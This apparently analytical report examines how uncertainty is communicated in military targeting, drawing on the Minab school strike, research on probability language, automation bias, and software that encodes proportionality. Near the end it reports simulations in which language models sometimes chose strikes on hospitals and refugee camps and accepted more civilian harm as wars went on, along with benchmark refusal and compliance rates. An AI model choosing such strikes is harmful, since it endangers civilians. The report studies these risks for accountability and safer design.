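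The legal outcome depends largely on whether recklessness is enough. Just Security reads the Rome Statute as requiring more. The UN mission treated recklessness as sufficient for a wilful attack, and the Yugoslavia tribunal had interpreted "wilfully" similarly in its *Galić* judgment. Even under the mission's standard, someone has to establish which risk the commanders knew they were taking. Suppose a commander approves 900 old entries and knows that about 18% of them are wrong. He can be almost certain that he will attack some civilian buildings, but he has no special reason to suspect any particular entry. It is harder to say whether ignoring the error rate makes him reckless about a particular school, and a court would want to know what the warnings contained and who read them.

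Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law of armed conflict is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) re-examined whether the evidence showed a violation, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. They then wrote a second article on American accountability, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

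### What Central Command changed

The investigation has been slow to produce lessons. Cohen reports that DIA analysts would almost always review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab. Central Command had also restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. A US official disputed the implication, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review and that its findings, submitted in April, needed further examination because the failures went back years.

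Central Command has made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether people are using a building for military or civilian purposes. Central Command has also added more open-source information on civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

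These measures address the right weakness, because a program that compares every entry with recent images and public maps can find mismatches without a reviewer first noticing something odd. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts had suggested an automatic check against services like Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. The human review matters because a mismatch does not settle a site's status. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school.

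No published figures show how many changed sites the new checks catch or how often they raise false alarms. It is also unclear whether a commander in a hurry can still bypass them. If so, the new alerts could fail in the next rush for targets, as the old ones did.

Maven cannot overwrite outdated entries in the authoritative intelligence databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it does not select or remove targets on its own. The restriction on overwriting makes sense, because software that could rewrite official records could also add its own mistakes to them. But when Maven flags a building as a probable school, someone has to correct the official record. Until they do, anyone who builds a target list directly from that record will still find the building listed as a military site, as Central Command's officers did seven years after the analyst's note.

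## Experiments on how people read uncertainty

Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly saw warnings that their intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. Software can display uncertainty correctly without changing what its users do. Researchers have tested whether readers understand the probability a writer had in mind, whether they trust it, and whether it changes their decisions. A format that helps with one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

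Much of this research is about intelligence analysts, who have written words like "probably" for presidents and generals for more than seventy years. Nobody in these experiments ordered a real attack, so applying the results to targeting takes some judgment.

### A serious possibility

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The policy planner was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and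 the highest was 80 to 20.

This was an informal poll of a few colleagues, and it measured only understanding. But those colleagues had written the sentence, so we would expect them to agree about its meaning more than its readers did. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from the same period, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. An officer who reads that there is "a serious possibility" that a family has moved back into a house could reasonably put the chance anywhere from one in five to four in five.

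Kent also found that professions used the same words differently. Photo interpreters called a site's function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the alternatives, a judgment Kent would have called "probable". Their "probable" was close to Kent's "almost certain", or about 93%. A "probable barracks" could therefore mean a 93% chance from one office and a 75% chance from another. A targeting decision aid that merges reports from several agencies would have the same problem if it copied their words without converting them.

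The essay opens with a briefing that separates object class from military use. An officer points to a map and reports a new airfield as a fact, because the camera has recorded it. In a separate sentence, he says that it is "almost certainly a military airfield", a judgment based on the aircraft parked there and the layout of the buildings.

### Words, numbers and both

Kent drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to percentages, but some of his colleagues thought it gave language a false precision. The current American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

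The table gives the upper part of the scale. The last column shows what each term would imply if analysts applied it to the statement "this man is a lawful target" and their judgments were perfectly calibrated.

| Term | Range in the directive | Men wrongly identified per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 450–550 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 200–450 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 50–200 |
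| Almost certain | 95–99% | 10–50 |

The probability ranges for phrases like "very likely" are wide for targeting decisions. An officer who attacks whenever the file reads "very likely" may be wrong about the legal status of anywhere from 50 to 200 men in every 1,000, and can't tell from the phrase how many.

Readers also don't keep to the directive's ranges when they interpret its terms. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the terms on 924 people online. Readers came closer to the official meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words in the text. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* because they thought the original measure of agreement was too harsh, but they still concluded that the agencies' methods fail to give writers and readers a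 shared meaning.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words alone, numbers alone and the two together in a further experiment with 1,202 people. Both formats with numbers produced better results than words alone on all three measures of agreement, and readers given numbers were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Earlier work on climate reports, with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, had also favoured the combined format.

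An organisation that insists on expressing probability in words can still choose better numerical ranges for them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence of how people already interpret the terms, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

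These results about understanding should apply fairly well to targeting, since an officer who reads "likely" in a target file is doing much the same thing as someone who reads it in a questionnaire. Military professionals might still do better than online volunteers.

### Twelve suspected insurgents

*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) reports an experiment with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart linking twelve people, identified only by letters, to a central point, and judged the probability that each person belonged to an insurgent group. Lavender's ratings reportedly addressed a similar question.

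Everyone did the task three times, once with each link labelled with a term such as "very likely", once with links that varied in darkness, and once with links that varied in thickness. The researchers did not say whether a darker or thicker line meant a higher probability, because they wanted to know whether people would read the charts the same way without instructions. Four of the twelve links were repeats under a new letter, to check whether participants gave the same answer to the same evidence.

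The participants' estimates followed the intended probabilities more closely with words than with thickness, and were more consistent on the repeated links. Darkness did not differ significantly from words on either measure. But people gave quite different estimates from one another in every format, and the analysts did not fully follow the official meanings of the terms. The analysts were reading English as a second language, as many officers in a NATO headquarters do.

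The experiment did not include a version with numbers, and it shows nothing about decisions because the participants had no strike to approve. But it is directly relevant to displays that shade suspects or buildings by probability, which a developer might choose because colour is quick to read on a crowded map. Two officers looking at the same dark grey line could infer different probabilities, and each might give a different answer an hour later.

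### When the reader has to calculate

Probability words cause more trouble when a judgment depends on several others. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues had people combine probabilities. People given single numbers were more accurate and coherent than those given words, partly because they did mental arithmetic while the others guessed. People given ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" did no better than those given words.

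Replacing probabilities with words can lose a lot of information, as the workshop in the first section shows. The analyst's four judgments (98%, 95%, 90% and 60%) multiplied to about 50%. On the directive's scale, they become "almost certain", "almost certain", "very likely" and "likely". Multiplying the bottoms of those four ranges gives 40%, and multiplying the tops gives 74%, so a reader would not know whether military use was more likely than not. The reader might well settle on "likely" because it is the weakest of the four words.

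People in a targeting cell who are tired and short of time are unlikely to calculate better than experimental participants. This favors letting software do the multiplication, provided that the officer can see the separate judgments and somebody has checked how those judgments depend on one another.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 distinguishes the likelihood an analyst assigns to an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. Confidence depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They must also describe the quality of their sources, including the age and "continued currency" of the information, which the Minab entry lacked.

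The distinction has confused both writers and readers. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, released in 2024, reports that senior officials had asked what confidence levels were supposed to convey, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". A label that is nearly always "moderate" is of little use, like an age warning that appears on nearly every target. The paper also considers some combinations nonsensical, for example when analysts say that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in this judgment.

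Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, recount how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden thought the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme, but analysts could not find the other parts of such a programme, so he could offer that conclusion only with low confidence. Bush decided that this did not justify a pre-emptive strike.

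The combination makes sense when a high probability comes mainly from background knowledge. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a doctor who calls a disease very unlikely because it is rare with one who says so after running a full set of tests on the patient. Similarly, if 95% of the men in a certain camp are fighters, any man there is 95% likely to be a fighter, even when there is no evidence about him in particular. As Sari argued about the duty to verify, knowing about a category is not the same as checking the person forces are about to attack.

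Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three parts:

- how reliable the available evidence is
- how widely reasonable analysts might disagree
- how much the estimate could change with new information

They tested these three parts on national security officials at the US National War College, who evaluated hypothetical high-stakes decisions. Each part separately influenced the officials' evaluations. In a second experiment, inexperienced online participants could distinguish the three parts when making their own political forecasts.

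During the search for Osama bin Laden, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was in the house at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". An average would have hidden the analysts' disagreement. Seeing that disagreement might have led a commander to ask what evidence they were interpreting differently.

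The third part is the most useful for targeting, because the duty to verify gives a commander a reason to wait when another look could change the estimate. The War College result suggests that officers can use such information. A survey could not show whether they would use it with aircraft already on the way, and someone would still have to assess honestly how far the estimate might move.

### What reaches the commander

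An estimate passes through several people before an attack, and each may restate it. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, explains that intelligence and operations staff use different terms for certainty. Analysts write "likely" or "high confidence", while commanders use legal phrases like "reasonably certain" to record that they have identified a military objective. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that the terms needed standardising. Voss finds little discussion between the two groups about how an analyst's assessment should lead to reasonable certainty.

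Suppose an analyst writes that a building is "likely" to be a headquarters and means 58%, which is within the directive's range. Voss expects some commanders would be surprised that "likely" can mean as little as 55%. If the commander takes it to mean about 80% and tells the military lawyer that he is reasonably certain, the lawyer may never learn that the analyst thought there was a 42% chance of error. This can happen even when the analyst and the commander are both honest and use terms their own professions accept.

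An assessment can be worded very strongly by the time it reaches the person who approves a strike. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, the officer with authority to approve it was told that the strike cell was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat it was tracking. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, among other factors. Voss also describes how people who find probabilities hard to handle either fully accept or fully reject uncertain evidence. One analyst may accept a report that is 70% likely to be true, and the next may build on it as fact.

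Readers may also take probability words as advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments that compared forecasts in words and in numbers. The words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and the numbers did the reverse. Compared with words, numbers helped the forecaster's credibility when a forecast gave an event a low probability and turned out wrong, hurt it when such a forecast turned out right, and made no difference for high probabilities.

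If this carries over to targeting, "likely hostile" may sound like a suggestion to attack, even if the analyst only meant to describe the evidence. The law leaves that decision to the commander, so this is another reason to prefer "60%", in addition to its clarity.

Writers can also exploit vague words. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, people communicated the probabilities of abstract events, and in the other, academics described research findings to government policymakers. The senders used language strategically when they wanted to persuade. No targeting staff took part, but they would have a similar incentive if their superiors complained that the list of targets was too short.

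### Whether numbers change decisions

Some intelligence officials have resisted percentages because a percentage might make a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on military officers, civilian officials and members of the public. Participants read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some saw probabilities in words and others saw the equivalent percentages. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

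On the whole, the people who saw numbers were more cautious about acting, whereas false assurance should have made them keener to act. The clearest result among professionals came from 199 students on an advanced military course, who read only a version of the hostage scenario with middling odds. The table gives their average ratings.

| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
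| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The drone strike scenario is the closest to this report's subject, but the evidence from it is weaker. Among members of the public, numbers reduced support for the strike by about a third of a point. Among the 208 officials in the main professional sample, the difference was less than a tenth of a point and could easily have been due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

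It is also unclear why numbers made people more careful. Perhaps readers took "likely" to mean more than the 65% the researchers assigned it. But Dhami and colleagues cite an early study in which readers of intelligence reports took such words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote them did, which would make people more careful with words than with numbers. "65%" may also make people think of the other 35%.

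Friedman and colleagues point out that extra caution isn't always right, because waiting also has drawbacks. In targeting, though, the duty to verify is already a reason to take another look where feasible. The experiment at least gives no support for hiding numbers from commanders to keep them from becoming reckless.

In the same research, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about foreign affairs were true, some using percentages and some using seven verbal categories. Using percentages made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate participants. So numbers seem to help people who read estimates but lead some of the people who make them to overstate their certainty.

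### How often "90%" is right

The largest test of such estimates is Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officers and civilian officials, the kind of people who approve military plans. They came from over forty NATO members and partners and were recruited through four military education programmes. Each answered 30 to 40 questions, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

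Statements that participants rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When participants were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. About two-thirds of the participants would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question.

These officials did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they were too certain, and such overconfidence can make a careful threshold ineffective. If a commander attacked only when he was 90% sure, but was right 57% of the time at that level, 43 of every 100 targets would be wrong instead of 10.

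That figure is not an estimate for air strikes, because the questions covered general knowledge and forecasts, and participants answered quickly, without files or colleagues. A planner with a week and a team of analysts may do much better. The result is more worrying for an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name, as the officers using Lavender reportedly did, because Friedman measured quick intuition.

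Friedman also found a bias towards believing whatever statement the question contained. Half of the participants might estimate the chance that Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, while the other half would estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should total 100%, but over 280 questions they totalled 110%.

The wording of a prompt could change an officer's estimate of how likely a building is to be a military objective. Suppose the evidence justifies a 70% probability that a house is in military use. Officers asked "Is this a military objective?" might say 75% on average, while officers asked "Is this a civilian home?" might say 35%, leaving only 65% for military use. Most targeting software begins with a proposed target, so officers answer the first question. Requiring each officer to estimate both probabilities would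 at least show when they don't add up to 100%, and it would better fit the presumption of civilian status.

Training helped a little. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before starting. Their average Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Both scores were worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering "50%" every time.

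In fuller training, people normally see their results and try again. That is difficult when nobody finds out who was in the house. An army could use old cases that investigators have resolved, but the dispute over Barisha shows that its own reviews may not reliably establish the right answers.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A developer may worry that users will stop trusting an aid that displays uncertainty. The best-known evidence on this question comes from research on public communication. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said in words that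 the true figure could be higher or lower.

Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words. Their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A range therefore seems to reduce trust only a little, and unlike a vague caveat, it shows how large the error might be.

An officer may kill someone because he trusted a casualty estimate, whereas a person reading the news has little to lose by trusting a migration figure. The aim in targeting is also different, because a weak estimate should lose some trust. If "between 2 and 40 civilians" makes a commander doubt that anyone knows who is in the building, the display has worked. The experiments are evidence against the claim that showing uncertainty would destroy confidence in everything an aid displays. They don't show what a commander would do with the range, and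 Mandel and colleagues' results suggest he would struggle to calculate with it.

### When the advice comes from AI

The main relevant experiments on AI advice date from before 2025, when models were much weaker. They are therefore better evidence about people than about how accurate a person and a current model would be together.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

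Short training courses are therefore a concern, because an officer who has had an afternoon's introduction to a system may be in the group that trusts it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and each aircraft had a definite identity that the researchers knew. Reliance may be harder to correct when judging whether a man belongs to an armed group, because an officer who accepts bad advice may never discover that it was bad.

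In theory, a confidence score should help people decide when to rely on a model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had participants predict people's incomes with help from a model about as accurate as they were. When participants saw confidence scores, their trust followed the model's confidence more closely, but the joint accuracy of participant and model did not improve. The researchers suggested that people also need information the model lacks, so that they can correct its mistakes.

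That condition also applies to targeting, whatever the model. An analyst may recognize from a score of 55% that a case is doubtful, but he can't resolve the doubt if he has only the same phone records as the software. He needs another source of information, such as a drone over the house or a colleague who knows the street. Better models make errors harder to catch in one respect, because the analyst sees fewer of them and gets less practice.

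A decision aid can also show several possible answers. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of labels large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. An easy image might produce "tank" alone, and a difficult one "truck, ambulance or bus". In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that included the right label equally often. The sets may help partly because their size shows how uncertain the model is.

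Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that prediction sets did no better than the model's top answer on easy images, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most with images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the set was small.

Unfamiliar images are common in war, and "truck or ambulance" would be a valuable output because ambulances have special protection in law. However, the 90% rate is an average over cases like those used to set it, so it may not hold in a new country or season. The rate also applies to object class, not legal status. If developers built a version with the labels "fighter" and "civilian", the set for a person of uncertain status would contain both, and the officer would learn only that the status was still in doubt.

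Research on warnings comes mostly from medicine, where software alerts doctors to dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of primary-care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and they were even less likely to accept repeated reminders.

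Many alerts concern risks that a doctor already knows about, and overriding those is correct, so these figures do not show that the doctors were careless. After overriding an alert, a doctor can still watch the patient and change the prescription, but a commander who dismisses a warning about a building cannot undo the strike and may never learn that he was wrong.

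## Attempts to put the legal tests into software

All the displays discussed so far leave the legal judgment to the reader. Some researchers have tried to build that judgment into the software, so that it would output "disproportionate" instead of "7.4 expected deaths". Such attempts are rare. Maathuis (2026) observes that there is plenty of software for logistics, targeting and risk analysis, but little of it weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

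### Three rules and two numbers

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a hypothetical targeting system designed around the law from the start. They describe a fully autonomous weapon, but note that a decision aid might need only its target-sorting and collateral-damage functions.

The program first lists the available decisions, each a combination of a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It gives every decision two numbers: MA, the expected military advantage, and IH, the expected incidental harm to civilians. Three legal rules then become comparisons:

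- Choice of target: if two targets offer a similar MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
- Proportionality: a decision is legal if IH / MA ≤ *p*, and otherwise illegal.
- Minimisation of harm: choose the decision with the lowest IH / MA.

Two more filters remove decisions that would break a weapons treaty or achieve less than the commander wants. A decision has to pass all five tests, and the program ranks those that do by military advantage.

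People supply most of the inputs. The commander sets the minimum goals. Annotators score sample attack results for military advantage, civilian harm and other factors, and a statistical model learns from their scores to score new results. Somebody also has to choose *p*, the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage, which Kwik and colleagues leave unspecified.

They want the legal tests to be explicit, so that anyone can see which test an attack failed. The parts that predict and score results could be neural networks whose workings are hard to follow.

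### A meeting in a hotel

The updated version, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), mentions an enemy high command that meets in a hotel or a museum. Neither paper works through a case, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose killing the assembled generals is worth 80 on the annotators' scale, the commander wants an expected advantage of at least 50, and *p* is 0.4. A small guided bomb has a 75% chance of killing the generals, with a harm score of 10, and a 25% chance of missing them and hitting more guests, with a harm score of 18. Its expected advantage is 0.75 × 80 = 60, and its expected harm is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12.

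| Decision | MA | IH | IH / MA | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on the hotel | 76 | 38 | 0.50 | No | No | Yes |
| Small guided bomb on the hotel | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wait and attack the generals' cars on the road | 32 | 2 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes | No |

No decision passes every test, so the program would recommend no attack. This is stricter than the law because, as Kwik and colleagues explain, a commander may reject a safer option if it gives up too much military advantage. The guided bomb fails only because the program compares it with an option the commander has already ruled out. If a programmer removed such options first, the guided bomb would pass.

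If the force had no guided bombs left and the generals were not going to travel by road, the large bomb would be the only option. Using it would be illegal if *p* were 0.4 and legal if *p* were 0.5, and Additional Protocol I gives no guidance on which value to choose. A fixed *p* treats proportionality as both a static threshold and a linear trade-off, and Maathuis criticises tools that do either.

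The minimisation rule has a different flaw, because it compares ratios instead of harm. An attack with an advantage of 110 and a harm of 20 ranks above one with an advantage of 50 and a harm of 10, even if the commander needed an advantage of only 50.

The scores are harder to defend than the formulae. Zurek and colleagues point out that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is much less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. If half the annotators score the museum at 10 and the other half at 50, the program may learn a value of 30, which none of them chose. Zurek and colleagues accept that this scoring is the main difficulty, and they suggest that a commander could do it instead. The program would then only divide one of the commander's numbers by the other and compare the result with *p*.

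### Where the doubt goes

The example assumes that the generals are in the hotel. If the intelligence made this only 70% likely, the 2022 design would have no obvious place to enter that figure, because it has no module for distinction. It does use probabilities for the results of an attack.

Zurek and colleagues added a module that removes attacks aimed at civilians, civilian objects or people who are hors de combat. They assume the module can be built, though they concede that recognising direct participation in hostilities would be much harder than telling a military aircraft from a civilian one. The module lists permitted decisions and has no category for "probably permitted". Somebody therefore has to turn the 70% into a yes or a no beforehand, which means choosing between rival readings of the doubt rule outside the formulae.

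A programmer might be tempted to treat doubt about the target as just another uncertain result. If *q* is the probability that the generals are there, the guided bomb's expected advantage is 60 × *q*, and it passes the proportionality test when

12 / (60 × *q*) ≤ 0.4, or *q* ≥ 50%

If the hotel were nearly empty and the expected harm only 1.2, the program would rate the bombing as proportionate even if the building was 95% likely to be an ordinary hotel. The commander's minimum goal might still rule out the attack, but that is a military requirement, not a legal one. Neither paper proposes this shortcut, but its result is another reason to settle a target's status before weighing harm against advantage.

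Zurek and colleagues also let the program ignore results with a probability below a cut-off, *t*, which they treat as having no reasonable chance of happening. For the earlier strike with a 10% chance of killing forty people, the expected number of deaths is four if *t* is 5% and zero if *t* is 15%. An officer who saw the zero could not tell that the cut-off had produced it.

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) presents a formal model and an experimental verification, and *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) is a position paper on the same subject. *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* instead uses a Bayesian network to represent how military, technical and ethical factors affect one another. Experiments can show that a program follows its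 own rules, but researchers would also need a set of attacks whose legality lawyers agree on to show that the program's answers are legally right.

### Language models that choose targets

A language model can read a description of a situation and propose an attack without a formula for proportionality. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what three models would propose in a simulated air war.

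Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

Drinkall counted the strikes that models chose in simulations on five purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and on five "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge and a power station. Each target had a casualty score, the average number of civilians killed in three real attacks on similar places. A bridge scored 5 and a hospital 210. Drinkall also measured the average score of the strikes a model chose and the highest score in each simulation.

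| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Only Llama and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference overall. Llama also had the highest casualty scores, significantly above GPT-4o's.

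A simulation with six countries could contain up to 252 actions, so even Llama chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. Random choices would have produced about 42 such strikes. The models mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably, and they accepted more harm as the war went on.

Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half of the available actions used force. The study also had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether officers playing the same game would have done better.

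The simulation's main limitation on the question of legal status is that its target list already gave the answer. A model that picked "civilian hospital" had been told what it was attacking. The simulation left out uncertain information, so a listed hospital could not turn out to be a barracks, or a listed barracks a school. The dual-use count is also hard to interpret because, as Drinkall notes, the law has no dual-use category, and the simulation did not provide the facts needed to decide whether a railway station was a military objective.

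### Newer models and unannounced constraints

Newer models have replaced all three. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, in January and February 2026. It used 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with legal problems such as human shields, heritage sites and military objectives next to protected buildings. The leading companies have released further models since the tests.

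They measured how many of the applicable legal constraints a model mentioned, how often its recommendation complied with the law, and how often it refused to answer.

| Model | Constraints identified | Complied | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
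| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The tasks differ too much from Drinkall's to show how far models have improved. In this test, models that identified more constraints also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to identify a constraint. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering helped.

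An army may want an aid built on a small model because it can run on a laptop after the enemy has jammed communications. Compressing Llama 3.2 3B to run faster cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgment. The three closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence and the legal dilemmas were similar. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an earlier test in which eight models received 322 prompts that openly asked for help with violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. But an officer who believes a school is a naval facility will not ask for help with attacking a school, so such refusals would not have protected the pupils in Minab.

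The scores also depend on the checklists and the judges. Three military lawyers wrote the checklists, and three of the nine language models under test used them to judge each answer, so these models may have favoured their own answers. For proportionality, the lawyers turned the comparison of harm and advantage into a checklist based on precedents. A compliance score of 92% therefore measures agreement with those checklists, which other lawyers might have written differently.

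### When a standard becomes a setting

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects that armed forces that use AI will have to convert rules throughout the law of targeting into precise values. The rules are open standards that rely on a reasonable commander's judgment, and programmers need something more exact.

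Vestner suggests that an army might apply the rule on doubt by requiring 80% certainty that a target is lawful, and that the figure could vary with the situation but should never be below 50%. Vestner also expects software to infer direct participation from behaviour, because the third condition for participation concerns the purpose of an act, which is hard to observe. For the man digging by the road, a programmer might treat digging near a patrol route at night as participation. That test would be easy to apply, but the result would no longer depend on whether he was trying to help one side.

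A precaution might similarly count as infeasible if it conflicted sharply with military needs and had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm. This threshold doesn't account for how many people the precaution could save. If two precautions conflicted equally sharply with military needs, and one had a 10% chance of saving forty people while the other had a 30% chance of saving one, the threshold would rule out the first and keep the second, even though the first would save four people on average and the second 0.3.

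Vestner thinks numbers need not make targeting less humane and could make the law clearer, since governments would have to state how they apply it and allies might agree on common numbers. Vestner also expects armies to use these numbers in decisions made without AI, because one set of definitions is simpler. If that happened, a figure that engineers needed for one program could become a whole army's working definition of "doubt", without any state having agreed to change the treaty.

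### Woodcock's objection

Taylor Woodcock, a legal researcher, worked with Zurek and two others on a model that weighs incidental harm against military advantage (Asser Institute, *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL*, 2022). But Woodcock also concluded, in a *Global Society* article summarised by the Asser Institute (2023), that decision aids cannot make the contextual, qualitative and value-laden judgments that proportionality requires.

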